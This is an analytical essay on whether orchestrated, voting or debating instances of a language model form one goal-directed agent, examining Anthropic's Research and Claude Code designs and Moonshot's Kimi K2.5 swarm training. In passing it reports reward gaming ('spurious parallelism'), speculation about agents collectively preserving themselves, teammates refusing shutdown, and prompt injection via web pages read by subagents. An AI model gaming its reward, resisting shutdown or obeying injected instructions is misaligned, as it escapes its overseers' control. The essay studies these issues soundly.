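# Orchestrators, voting and debate: do they make many instances of a language model act as one agent?

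## What it would take for many model instances to act as one optimizer

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Its owner can run as many copies as the hardware allows, and developers now build systems in which several copies work on one task. One copy may plan a piece of software while others write and test the parts, or twenty copies may answer the same question while an ordinary program picks the most frequent answer. Researchers call these multi-agent systems. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists uses ranging from scientific research and software engineering to health care and financial analysis.

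Copies of the same model often disagree, so a system built from them needs a procedure for handling disagreement. A good procedure can improve the result, but a better result does not show that the procedure makes the copies into one agent with one goal. The question matters for safety because a developer who has tested each copy alone has not tested what the group pursues.

An *instance* is one running copy of a model, with its own prompt and context. The *context* is the text available to an instance when it produces its next output: its instructions, the conversation so far, and any files or messages it has received. The *harness* is the ordinary software around the models, which starts instances, passes messages between them and enforces rules.

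### How identical copies come to differ

All instances of a model share the same weights, the numbers fixed by training. At each step, the model uses the weights and the context to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The harness draws a token from that distribution, adds it to the context and repeats the step. Because the weights are constant, two instances can differ only in their contexts or in the tokens drawn.

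Much of the difference between instances comes from the prompt, since a developer may tell one instance to write code and another to look for faults in it. Their contexts then drift apart as they work, because each instance reads different files and receives different messages. Tools add to the drift. Two instances that run a program's tests five minutes apart may see different results if a third has edited a file in between.

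Even two instances with the same context can diverge by chance. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. The two instances then choose different tokens with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. Each instance continues from its own text, so one early difference can lead to quite different plans. A developer can remove most of this randomness by always taking the most likely token, but the other differences remain. However, shared weights tend to give all the instances the same blind spots. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, lists homogeneity and correlated failures among the dangers of networks of agents.

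Suppose three instances, A, B and C, are all changing an online shop's checkout program, and customers report that some orders have the wrong total. A has found a suspicious rounding step in the function that computes tax and concluded that the fault lies there. B has read the server's log, in which every wrong total belongs to an order in a foreign currency, and blames the currency conversion. A and B have a *conflict of belief*, which means that they give different answers to a question that has a right answer. "Belief" here means only the answer that an instance gives and acts on. Evidence can settle this kind of conflict. If a foreign order still has the wrong total after someone removes the rounding step, A's explanation fails.

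C's prompt tells it to make the checkout faster, so it changes the program to store exchange rates for an hour instead of fetching them for each order. B's prompt puts correct totals first, so B undoes the change. B and C may agree on every fact, including how much time the stored rates save and how many cents off they make some totals. They have a *conflict of aim*, a disagreement over which sub-goal comes first, and no test of the program will resolve it until someone ranks speed against exactness. Both prompts may well come from the shop owner's single instruction to "fix the checkout". A shared goal can still lead to conflicts of aim if it doesn't rank its sub-goals.

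Hammond and colleagues make a similar distinction between failures of cooperation. They call a failure "miscoordination" if the agents have the same goal and "conflict" if their goals differ. Miscoordination also includes accidents that involve no disagreement. For example, A and B might agree on the fault, each repair it in a separate copy of the file, and lose one repair when the second copy overwrites the first.

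### Procedures for settling disagreement

An *orchestrator* is an instance or program that receives a whole task, divides it among other instances, and combines their reports into a final result. Those instances are its *subagents*, or workers. An orchestrator can address conflicts of aim through the prompts it writes. For example, it could prevent the conflict between B and C by stating in both prompts that exact totals come before speed. Its ability to resolve conflicts of belief depends on what the reports contain. If B's report omits the server log, the orchestrator has no evidence against A's report.

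A *majority vote* selects the answer that most instances gave independently. If the most common answer has less than half the votes, it is called a plurality. The harness can count the votes if the answers are easy to compare, such as numbers or choices from a list. Voting suits conflicts of belief when each instance is right more often than not and their errors seldom coincide. It can also decide between speed and exactness, but that choice may not carry over to the next decision, and majorities on connected questions can contradict one another. An impossibility theorem on group judgments generalizes this last problem.

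In *multi-agent debate*, the instances read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. B can show A the log, and A may then drop its theory about rounding. A plain vote can't pass on such evidence. If the debate ends without agreement, a vote or a judge is still needed to choose an answer. If it ends in agreement, A may only have given way to a confident message. Debate has less effect on the instances' aims. It may reveal that B and C read the owner's wishes differently, but it doesn't change the instruction in C's prompt to prioritize speed.

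The *arbiter*, or judge, is an instance, program or person that decides between conflicting outputs, with or without seeing the reasons for them. Automatic tests could decide between A and B, but deciding between B and C requires a ranking of the aims, which somebody has to write down or the arbiter has to improvise. An arbiter that runs on the same weights as the instances it judges may also repeat their mistakes.

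In *hierarchical delegation*, some subagents assign work to subagents of their own. The top instance receives a goal, and each manager gives narrower goals to the instances below it and gets summaries back. The lowest manager that two workers share can decide either kind of conflict between them, within its own instructions and based on the summaries it has. However, each level restates the goal, so the goal can shift on the way down even if every instance follows its instructions exactly.

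### A behavioural standard

All of these procedures produce decisions, but *goal integration* requires more. It brings the aims that several instances pursue under one objective that governs their joint behaviour. Complete goal integration would produce a *coherent optimizer*, a system whose choices an observer can predict well, across many situations, by assuming that it pursues one stable objective. In symbols, there is a function U over outcomes, the same in every situation, such that in each situation s the system takes, at least roughly, the action a with the highest expected value E[U | a, s].

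The definition looks only at behaviour, so applying it doesn't require finding the goal inside any component. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who counts a thing as an intentional agent if we can predict what it does by treating it as having beliefs and goals. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, discusses this test alongside the better-known Turing test and notes that philosophers often apply it to organized groups.

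Taken loosely, the definition would fit every system. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) observe in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that any system maximizes a constant utility function, one that gives every outcome the same value, but this predicts nothing about what the system will do. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its way of choosing changes with some change elsewhere in the system. A claim of coherence should meet a stricter test, in which the observer names the objective beforehand and the objective rules out some behavior. If the checkout group puts exact totals first, it will drop the stored exchange rates, refuse a faster but approximate tax table, and repair a wrong total before it repairs a slow page. If it does the first two but neglects the third, that is evidence against the hypothesis.

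Such a test needs a long record of choices in varied situations. Without that record, an evaluator can still learn a good deal about a system by asking four narrower questions.

1. Who supplied the objective? A person may have written it, training may have instilled it, or the instances may have arrived at it among themselves. If it sits in a prompt, the group's unity may amount to common obedience to one text.
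2. Where does the system settle disagreement? The place may be one instance's context, a counting rule in the harness, or a human being outside the system. There may also be no such place, in which case the last edit wins.
3. Does coordination survive rewording? *Prompt dependence* is the degree to which coordination changes when someone rewords the instructions and the task stays the same. An objective that belongs to the system should not vanish with a synonym.
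4. Does the system correct a part that departs from the goal? If C keeps putting the stored rates back, a group that pursues exact totals will overrule C, reassign its work or shut it down. A group that merely happened to agree will carry on as before.

A high score doesn't show that a group of instances acts as one optimizer. If three instances each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 per cent of the time, with independent errors, their majority vote is correct with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. Accuracy rises by more than eight percentage points even though the instances never exchange a message and the calculation doesn't assume a shared goal. A group can also pursue one objective with complete consistency and be bad at it.

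Fan and colleagues make the related argument that ordinary task scores in multi-agent research mix gains from collaboration with gains from extra computation. They propose the ratio Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S, where Φ_M is the performance of the multi-agent system and Φ_S is the best performance a single agent can achieve with the same amount of computation. Only a value above 1 points to a gain from collaboration. In the voting example, a single agent with enough computation for three answers could sample three times, keep the most frequent answer and reach the same 78.4 per cent, so Γ would be 1. The ratio is a fairer measure of collaboration than raw accuracy, but it still compares only performance. Even a Γ of 2 would not show who supplied the objective or what happens to a part of the system that abandons it.

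### Whether a group can be an agent

List and Pettit (2011), in *Group agency*, hold that group agents really exist, over and above the individuals who compose them, and they draw on social choice theory, the study of how groups combine opinions and preferences. An agent in their sense has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both. They treat these conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient, according to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016). The conditions don't require a brain, so a company or a court can qualify if its organization gives it beliefs and goals of its own and leads it to act on them.

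List supports this realism with an argument from explanation. Economists and political scientists cannot make sense of what some firms and states do without ascribing goals to them, and if we need a property to explain a thing's behaviour, we have a provisional reason to think the thing has it. List acknowledges that this argument does not apply to every group. Pedestrians who happen to be on the same street do not form an agent, because ascribing a goal to them explains nothing. Workers on strike coordinate and may share intentions, but only the individuals are agents. A group can still be an agent when its members disagree deeply about its direction.

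On this account, language model instances can disagree and still form a group agent, and working together smoothly is not enough to make them one. The standard is also rather strict, because attributing a goal to the whole system explains little if the orchestrator's prompt already explains everything the system does. Lewis-Martin (2022), in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, says it is contested how far the account extends, even for human groups.

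In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler expected highly capable AI to take the form of many services, each performing bounded tasks, and he argued against the assumption that a collection of rational AI systems must amount to one powerful agent. People who make that assumption often cite John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it maximized the expected value of some utility function. Drexler replied that these conditions are easy to meet. A system meets them if it does nothing, values all outcomes equally, or acts only once.

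A group of rational agents is also not necessarily rational as a whole. There is no canonical way to add up the utilities of several agents, and game theory shows that rational agents can end up with one outcome even when another would be better for some of them and worse for none. Developers may even want the parts to oppose each other, with one service proposing actions and another criticizing them. Drexler's most basic objection is that a client can talk to one agent or to its competitor, and a model that treats them as one entity leaves this option out.

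These arguments show that a collection need not become one agent, but they do not show that it will not. Two of them are also weaker when the parts are instances of a language model. Drexler says that services can avoid collusion if they are fixed functions, which cannot negotiate or adapt to another agent's purpose, but instances that read each other's messages do adapt, even with fixed weights. The other argument depends on the user being able to choose whom to address, which is impossible where the harness lets the user speak only to an orchestrator. Drexler himself acknowledges the risk, writing that the unintended emergence of problematic agent behaviour "must be a real concern".

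Hammond and colleagues illustrate that concern with termites. No single termite has the goal of building a mound, but attributing that goal to the colony may predict its behavior very well. Similarly, they imagine moderation bots on a social network that are each programmed only to increase engagement or filter out unwelcome posts, but together push users' political views in one direction. They also suggest that agents which come to rely on one another might act as a group to preserve themselves, even if none of them does so alone. Nobody would have supplied the objective in either case, so a developer would not find it by reading every prompt.

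Both cases are thought experiments. Hammond and colleagues call the discussion of emergent goals in advanced AI "necessarily quite speculative". In early 2025 they knew of no example of collective agency among agents built on language models, though they did know of simple robots, modelled on termites, that build large structures without central control. Like Dennett, they would attribute a goal to a group only where doing so helps predict its behaviour. Jørgensen and colleagues have since turned this idea into a formal test and tried it on voting rules.

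## Anthropic's Research system: one lead agent and its subagents

An orchestrator is the most direct way to make several instances work toward one goal. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses one in Research, a feature that answers complex questions by searching the web and any files and mail the user has connected. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system* (13 June 2025) describes the design and many of its early faults.

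The software developer Simon Willison noted that the company also released example prompts from the system. ArthurChiao (2025), in *[译] Anthropic 是如何构建 Multi-Agent Research 系统的(2025)*, reprinted them in English beneath a Chinese translation of the post. The prompts in the live product may differ from these.

### One query from start to finish

The lead agent first classifies the request. Some questions, such as what caused the 2008 financial crisis, call for several views of one subject. Others split into parts that different instances can research independently. One example in the lead agent's prompt is a request to compare the tax systems of the EU countries. A few questions, like the population of Tokyo, need only one short search.

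The lead then writes a plan and saves it to a memory outside its context. The system truncates the context once it passes 200,000 tokens, which could otherwise erase the plan.

In the plan for the tax question, one subagent first fetches the current list of EU members. Four more then work in parallel on the northern, western, eastern and southern countries. Each has its own context and search tools. It searches, reads the results, works out what is still missing and searches again until it has enough, then sends the lead a condensed report.

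The lead compares the reports and decides whether they answer the question. If they don't, it can start more subagents or change its plan. Once it has enough material, it writes the final report itself, since its prompt forbids delegating this to a subagent. A citation agent, which is a separate instance, then receives the report and the source documents and attaches sources to claims, and the result goes to the user.

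The citation agent can do little about a false claim. It is allowed to add a citation only where a document directly supports the text, so an unsupported claim may end up without one. But it must not change the report, including its spacing, and the system rejects its output if the wording differs. Anthropic describes no step in which the citation agent reports a problem to the lead agent.

### What a subagent knows, and what its report leaves out

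Every subagent starts with the same general prompt, which covers search technique, source quality and limits on effort, and identifies the instance as part of a team. The prompt has no fixed place for the user's question, so a subagent can learn about the overall goal only from the lead's task description.

Anthropic instructs the lead agent to give subagents background on the user's question and on how their part fits the plan, "as appropriate". The prompt's example of a good task description is a long paragraph on the semiconductor supply chain, which lists companies, industry bodies and government sites to consult and outlines what the report should cover. It leaves out the background, so a subagent could complete the task without learning what the user asked or why.

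Anthropic's earlier teaching example, *Orchestrator workers* (2024), instead presents a short program that gives every worker the original task word for word, along with its own part. The workers were still inconsistent in the run that Anthropic prints. The task is to write a product description for an eco-friendly water bottle, and the code also supplies a list of features that begins with "plastic-free". The prompt templates have no slot for this list, so neither the orchestrator nor the workers receive it. One worker describes a stainless steel bottle with a cap of recycled polypropylene, and another describes a bottle made entirely of recycled plastic. The program returns both texts because it checks only for empty answers. It has no step that combines the results, so no instance could see the contradiction.

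The lead agent in Research is in that position, but it works from summaries. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, which Anthropic published in September 2025, returns to this design. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a summary of the post, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and typically returns 1,000 to 2,000. If a subagent used 40,000 tokens and returned 2,000, the lead would receive one twentieth as much text. It would not see the pages the subagent read, the searches that found nothing or the sources the subagent rejected. Anthropic accepts this loss deliberately. The full text from five such subagents would fill the lead's 200,000-token context.

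Some instructions in the subagents' prompt limit the damage. A subagent must flag doubtful sources and mark predictions as predictions. If two sources conflict and it can't reconcile them, it must report both versions and let the lead decide. The lead thus settles conflicts of belief, but only those that a subagent notices and passes on. Suppose the subagent for southern Europe finds two figures for Spain's corporate tax rate, wrongly concludes that the correct one is out of date, and reports only the other. The lead then receives the wrong figure with no sign that the sources conflicted.

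In its June post, Anthropic compares this kind of loss to the game of telephone. It recommends that subagents store finished work, such as code or a long report, in a file and send the lead only a reference to it. This keeps the original intact, but the lead benefits only if it opens the file, which uses some of the context that the summary was meant to save.

### The internal evaluation

Despite these losses, a system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent on Anthropic's internal research evaluation. The system did especially well on questions that split into independent parts. For example, when asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, the agents divided the work and found the correct answers, while the single agent searched step by step and failed.

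The 90.2 per cent is a relative gain, so it could be a rise from 30 to 57 points out of 100, or from 50 to 95. Anthropic published neither the two scores nor the number of questions. It used a language model to grade research reports for accuracy, citations, completeness, choice of sources and use of tools, but did not say whether that grader produced this figure. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent* repeated the number as the result of internal tests, without an independent check.

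Anthropic also did not hold computation equal between the single agent and the multi-agent system. In its data, single agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many. The multi-agent system would therefore use nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent (15 / 4 = 3.75). These are typical values across many kinds of work, and the ratio in the evaluation may have been different.

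Anthropic credits the extra tokens with most of the benefit. It analysed performance on BrowseComp, an OpenAI test of finding obscure information on the web, and found that three factors explained 95 per cent of the variance. Token use alone explained 80 per cent, and the number of tool calls and the choice of model explained the other 15. Predicting the scores from token use alone would therefore give a mean squared error one fifth as large as always guessing the average.

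That is a correlation, and its size depends on how widely token use varied among the runs. It also comes from a different test than the 90.2 per cent gain, so it doesn't show that four fifths of that gain came from using more tokens. Anthropic's data also suggest that the choice of model matters, since moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

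A single agent also might not have caught up just by using more tokens, because everything it reads goes into one context of limited size, whereas each subagent has a fresh one. The extra tokens may help because they are spread across separate contexts. Measuring how much the lead's division of labour adds beyond that requires comparisons at equal token use, which other researchers have since made.

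### Failures of delegation

The post reports that early versions started 50 subagents for simple queries, searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, and let agents distract each other with constant updates. When Anthropic's staff ran the exact prompts and tools in a simulation and watched step by step, they saw agents continue after they had enough results, write overlong search queries and pick the wrong tools. Human testers also noticed that the agents tended to choose content farms (sites that publish cheaply produced text designed to rank high in search results) over lower-ranked academic papers and personal blogs.

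Delegation failed most clearly when the lead agent gave its subagents short instructions, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". Given that instruction, one subagent investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Each subagent had followed its instruction, which was broad enough to cover both topics. Hammond and colleagues would call this miscoordination, because the subagents' aims did not conflict.

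Anthropic corrected these faults mainly by rewriting the prompts. The lead must now give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. The semiconductor paragraph in the published prompt is a corrected version of the failed instruction, and its first sentence specifies the situation "as of 2025". Anthropic also added advice on judging sources to address the problem with content farms.

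Anthropic put numbers in the prompt to keep the lead agent from creating too many subagents. The prompt specifies one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for finding a simple fact, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research. The example prompt that ArthurChiao reprints has a finer scale, with a default of three subagents and a limit of 20 unless the task strictly requires more. The system terminates any subagent that makes more than 20 tool calls.

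The rules in the subagents' prompt are not entirely consistent. It sets a budget of under five tool calls for simple tasks but later requires at least five. It allows up to fifteen for the most difficult tasks but later advises against more than ten. Each instance has to resolve such contradictions alone, so two instances may resolve them differently.

In almost all of these cases, people found and repaired the fault. The one partial exception was an agent Anthropic built to try out faulty tools dozens of times and rewrite their descriptions, which cut the time later agents took to complete their tasks by 40 per cent. This agent improved the tools for future work and did not supervise subagents during a query.

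Anthropic also warns that "small changes to the lead agent can unpredictably change how subagents behave". The lead writes each subagent's task, so a developer who edits the lead's prompt indirectly changes the subagents' prompts, which no person has checked. Anthropic therefore recommends prompts that set out how to divide the work, which methods to use and how much effort to spend, rather than strict instructions alone.

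The company gives no example or measurement of such a change. It does say that early in development one prompt adjustment might raise a success rate from 30 to 80 per cent, which suggests that wording strongly affects how agents in general perform. Neither remark shows that the system's goal changes with the wording, since subagents could search differently while still trying to answer the same question. To tell a change of goal from a change in search method, an experimenter has to keep the task fixed and vary only the instructions, as researchers have since done with a guessing game.

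### Is the lead agent's goal the system's goal?

Judging by its design, there is a fairly good case that the system acts as one agent. The lead's prompt makes the user's query its "primary goal". The lead creates every subagent to help with that query, and it writes the final answer. Someone who assumes that the whole system is trying to answer the query will predict much of what it does.

The assumption is less reliable when a subagent misreads its assignment. Suppose the lead in the tax example asks for each country's corporate tax rate. Three subagents report the rate set by law, and the fourth reports the effective rate, the share of profit that companies pay in tax after deductions. In the June 2025 system, the lead waited for each set of subagents to finish before continuing. It could not steer them while they worked, and they could not coordinate with each other. The fourth subagent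 would therefore finish collecting the wrong figures, and the lead would receive a list of percentages that looked much like the others.

If the report labels its figures "effective", the lead can see the mismatch and start another subagent. Its prompt instructs it to watch for discrepancies and to verify information by careful reasoning. If the summary omits the label, the lead can only judge from the summary whether the numbers look plausible. It could check them itself, but it is instructed to leave primary research to the subagents in most cases and to stop once it has a good enough answer. A report on the wrong year, as in the semiconductor case, should be easier to catch, but Anthropic doesn't report that a lead caught that mistake. The remedy it describes is a better instruction from the start.

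The lead agent can correct a subagent that departs from the goal, but only afterwards, and it relies on summaries that may hide the departure. Anthropic has not published how often this succeeds. Its account suggests that the group's unity comes largely from the user's query and the prompts that Anthropic wrote for the lead and the subagents.

List's argument from explanation therefore gives little reason to ascribe a further goal to the whole system. The texts also explain its behaviour better than such a goal would. An observer who assumed that the early system was trying to answer queries efficiently would not have expected it to create 50 subagents for a simple question. The same assumption fits the later system, but it fits because Anthropic put the right numbers in the prompt.

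### Later subagents and agent teams

Anthropic also offers subagents in Claude Code, its programming tool. Catherine Wu, the tool's product manager, announced on 15 October 2025, in a statement quoted by Willison, that Haiku 4.5 now powered Explore, a subagent that searches a program's files, while Sonnet 4.5 remained Claude Code's default model. As in Research, the instances can therefore have different weights. In July 2026 Anthropic published an example called "Advisor", in which a mid-tier model holds the task, does the work and consults a more capable model partway through.

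By autumn 2026, some of the limits of the Research design no longer applied to Claude Code. According to *Create custom subagents*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for the product, subagents now run in the background by default, so the main instance can continue while they work. But the main instance still writes each subagent's task, even when the user asks for a particular subagent by name, and gets back only a summary. The Explore subagent also starts without the files in which developers keep their standing instructions for a project, which saves time and money but gives it less information about what the user wants.

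The harness attaches a header to each subagent's report, stating that any instructions or approvals inside it carry no authority from the user. Anthropic added the header because a subagent may have read a web page containing instructions aimed at the main instance. The main instance therefore receives the report as material from a possibly unreliable source, even though it and the subagent are working on the same request.

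*Agent teams* differ more from the original design. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* still described them as experimental in autumn 2026, and they are off by default. A lead starts several teammates, each a full Claude Code session. Teammates can message each other and claim tasks from a shared list, and the user can instruct any of them directly. A new teammate receives the project's standing instructions and a prompt from the lead, but not the lead's conversation with the user. Precise assignments seem to matter here too. Osmani, in *Claude Code Swarms*, warns that a request such as "Build me an app" wastes tokens, while assigning five clearly defined parts of a program produces good results.

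The lead has rather little authority over its team. When a teammate has to submit a plan before editing, Claude Code approves the plan immediately, without the lead reviewing it. A teammate can refuse the lead's request to shut down if it explains why. Two teammates that edit the same file overwrite each other's work, so Anthropic advises users to give each one separate files.

The lead sometimes starts doing its teammates' work instead of waiting for them, or treats the team's work as finished while tasks remain open. Anthropic advises the user to tell the lead to wait in the first case and to keep going in the second.

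## Kimi K2.5's agent swarm: an orchestrator trained by reinforcement learning

Anthropic improved its lead agent's delegation mainly by rewriting prompts, whereas the Chinese developer Moonshot AI has tried to build the skill into the model's weights. Its model Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, has a mode called Agent Swarm, in which one instance creates subagents and gives them work in parallel. Moonshot trained the model for this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and an algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An orchestrator that has learned when to delegate might depend less on handwritten rules.

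### Which part learns

*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), the model's technical report, describes an orchestrator with the usual search, browsing and programming tools and two more for delegation. One creates a subagent with a name and standing instructions. The other sends a named subagent a task, which the subagent works on in its own context before returning a single message. Nobody defines the roles in advance, so the orchestrator has to decide whether a question needs, say, a physics researcher or a fact checker.

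Only the orchestrator learns during this training. The subagents run on earlier saved versions of the model, whose weights Moonshot keeps frozen. The algorithm doesn't train on the text they write, and it treats their reports like the results of a web search. Moonshot starts with small subagents, which need less compute, and later switches to larger ones.

Freezing the subagents avoids part of the problem of *credit assignment*, or working out which decisions were responsible for a result. Suppose the orchestrator asks five subagents for one fact each, four answer correctly, and the fifth makes a mistake that makes the final answer wrong. If all five learned from the failure, training would discourage the four correct answers. It could also reward a subagent's mistake when the final answer was still correct. The Kimi Team's second reason for freezing the subagents is that training everything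 together is unstable.

All the orchestrator's decisions in an attempt still share one score. The model attempts each problem several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with their average. If four attempts earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so the algorithm reinforces the two successes with a weight of 0.5 and discourages the two failures equally. That weight applies to everything the orchestrator wrote in the attempt, including a pointless assignment that happened to do no harm. Averaging over many attempts may correct such errors, but slowly. *COLLATOR* (2026), a later paper on trained orchestration, makes the general point that rewards for a whole run don't identify what each decision contributed. It turns to counterfactual reinforcement learning, a family of methods that estimate how the result would have changed under a different decision.

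### What the reward pays for

Moonshot calls its method Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning, or PARL. The reward for one attempt is

r_PARL(x, y) = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf(x, y)

Here x is the task and y is the system's solution. The term r_perf scores how good the solution is, r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, and r_finish is the rate at which subagents complete their assigned subtasks. The Kimi Team do not publish the values of λ₁ and λ₂, which set the weights of r_parallel and r_finish.

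The term r_parallel counters what the Kimi Team call *serial collapse*, in which the orchestrator settles into doing everything itself. An orchestrator that still delegates badly will often do worse than one that works alone, so training on results can discourage delegation before the orchestrator gets good at it.

Rewarding the orchestrator for starting subagents creates the opposite problem, *spurious parallelism*, where it can earn the reward by starting many subagents without dividing the work usefully. Moonshot added r_finish to reward completed subtasks as well. An orchestrator could presumably exploit this term too, by assigning trivial subtasks that always finish. However, Moonshot reduces both λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, which leaves only the reward for the solution.

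Time gives the orchestrator another incentive to divide work well. Moonshot limits each attempt by its *critical steps*, the number of steps along the longest path through the run:

CriticalSteps = Σₜ (S_main⁽ᵗ⁾ + maxᵢ S_sub,i⁽ᵗ⁾)

The run has stages t = 1, …, T. S_main⁽ᵗ⁾ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, usually one, and S_sub,i⁽ᵗ⁾ is the number subagent i takes in that stage. Only the slowest subagent in each stage counts, because the others work at the same time.

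Suppose a question requires 60 searches. An orchestrator that spends one step assigning 20 searches to each of three subagents and one step writing the answer uses 1 + 20 + 1 = 22 critical steps. If it gives one subagent 40 searches and the other two 10 each, it uses 42. Adding a fourth subagent that does 20 useless searches to the even split leaves the count at 22, although the total rises from 62 steps to 82. The measure rewards dividing the work evenly, but it doesn't penalize useless work done in parallel with useful work.

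The training tasks also favour delegation. They involve searches across many independent sources, questions with several lines of reasoning, long documents and large batches of downloads. A single agent can hardly finish them within its limits. Their prompts do not tell the model to work in parallel.

### Results against a single agent

Moonshot compared the swarm with a single K2.5 agent on three tests. BrowseComp, which Anthropic also used, tests finding obscure facts on the web. WideSearch requires gathering many facts from many sources. The third test is Moonshot's own. The scores are percentages. For WideSearch, the score is F1, which combines the share of reported items that are correct with the share of required items that the system found.

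| Test | Single agent | Agent Swarm | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 | 17.8 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 | 6.3 |
| In-house Swarm Bench | 41.6 | 58.3 | 16.7 |

Moonshot made all of these measurements itself. The BrowseComp scores come from single runs, and the WideSearch scores are averages over four. Moonshot wrote the in-house test to include tasks that benefit from parallel work.

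The swarm's lead on BrowseComp falls from 17.8 points to 3.5 against a stronger single agent. In the comparison above, the single agent failed any question on which it ran out of context. When Moonshot let it discard its history at a set length and carry on, it scored 74.9. This change added 14.3 points, about 80 per cent of the swarm's gain. The Kimi Team itself describes the swarm, with its separate contexts, as a form of context management.

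On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and the gap widened at higher targets. As the target F1 rose from 30 to 70 per cent, the single agent's time went from about 1.8 to over 7 units, while the swarm's stayed between about 0.6 and 1.6. *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot AI's announcement of the model, counts this saving in critical steps and then converts it to wall-clock time. It also claims an 80 per cent cut in running time in internal evaluations, but doesn't name the tasks.

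The often repeated limits of 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls also come from the announcement and don't appear in the technical report. Moonshot doesn't report the average number of subagents or the total tokens used in the three tests. On BrowseComp, it allowed the orchestrator 15 steps and each subagent up to 100, so ten subagents could take 1,000 steps in total. Without the token totals, nobody can calculate Fan and colleagues' ratio, which compares a group with a single agent on equal computation.

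### The puppeteer orchestrator

*Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (Dang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system that also paired a learning orchestrator with fixed agents, but rewarded the orchestrator differently. At each step the orchestrator, called a puppeteer, chooses which agent from a fixed pool should act next, based on the task and the work so far, but it doesn't write assignments. Each agent consists of a model, a way of reasoning (such as criticism or summary) and a set of tools. A majority vote combines the outputs at the end.

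The puppeteer receives a score r for the final answer, which is 0 or 1 where there is a correct answer and lies between 0 and 1 for open-ended work. The reward is R_T = r − λC_T at the last step T and Rₜ = γRₜ₊₁ − λCₜ at each earlier step, where Cₜ is a penalty for the step. The penalty is Cₜ = F · log(1 + t/φ), where F reflects the computation used in the step and φ is the maximum number of steps, so it increases with t. λ sets the weight of computation against quality, and γ, here 0.99, slightly discounts later rewards. Unlike Moonshot's critical steps, this reward penalizes computation as well as length.

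Dang and colleagues tested it on arithmetic, general knowledge, software writing and sentence composition, with scores from 0 to 1. With a pool of large models, training raised the average score from 0.6893 to 0.7731. With a mixed pool of small models, the average rose only from 0.6273 to 0.6324, and the scores for arithmetic and software fell. When every small agent ran on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, the average rose from 0.5068 to 0.6147. The benefit of learning to direct agents therefore depends heavily on which agents are in the pool. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) says more generally that when subagents are frozen, the skills in the pool limit how much an orchestrator can gain.

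Early in training, the puppeteer's runs contained several separate chains of agents. Later runs had fewer paths, concentrated on a few "hub" agents, and work more often returned to an agent that had already acted. In one example, a single agent reasoning by itself replaced an exchange between two agents. Dang and colleagues attribute the improvement in scores to these compact, cyclic patterns, since a returning agent can check and refine earlier work. Scores did rise alongside both trends, but that doesn't show that the cycles caused the rise.

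Token use also fell in almost all settings. With large models the puppeteer learned to stop earlier and use fewer agents, whereas K2.5's orchestrator learned to run more of them at once. The systems and tasks differ in many ways, but the rewards probably explain much of the contrast. Dang and colleagues penalized computation, while Moonshot's limit counted only the longest path. So neither pattern is good evidence of how a group of models would organize itself without such incentives from its developer.

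### What the training unifies

When the reward depends on the outcome of a whole run, it depends on how the orchestrator's decisions work in combination. A good report from one subagent brings no reward if the orchestrator ignores it and gives a wrong answer. Training therefore favours assignments, checks and summaries that improve the joint result, even where the prompt doesn't require them. This is a kind of goal integration, but it takes place inside the orchestrator.

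The subagents are frozen, so they learn nothing from the joint result. Each one works on the task it receives, and if the orchestrator asks for figures from the wrong year, PARL hasn't trained the subagent to object. The orchestrator can learn to use its subagents better by writing clearer tasks, much as it can learn to write better search queries.

The distinction may be less sharp in the finished product. The Kimi Team describe the subagents in their tests as "K2.5-based" but don't say whether these run on the final weights. If they do, each subagent also has any changes that the orchestrator's training made to those weights. Each subagent still has a separate context, though, so it could share the orchestrator's disposition to serve the user without knowing what the user asked.

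Training an orchestrator on a reward also doesn't guarantee that it pursues what the reward was meant to measure. In spurious parallelism, a small example, an observer could have predicted the swarm's behaviour quite well by assuming that it was trying to start as many subagents as possible, but poorly by assuming that it was trying to solve the task. Such a swarm is unified around an objective that its developer did not want. The correction came from outside the system, when Moonshot noticed the problem and changed the reward.

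Training has not removed written coordination rules either. According to the delegation tool's description in the swarm tests, the orchestrator could "launch multiple agents concurrently whenever possible". In the longest run that the Kimi Team print, a user asks for a web page about 32 videos of a computer game. In its reasoning, the orchestrator cites a rule from a file of standing instructions, which is that subagents should handle large videos in parallel. It then starts 32 subagents. The trained habit and the written rule both favour this choice, so we can't tell from this example how much each contributed.

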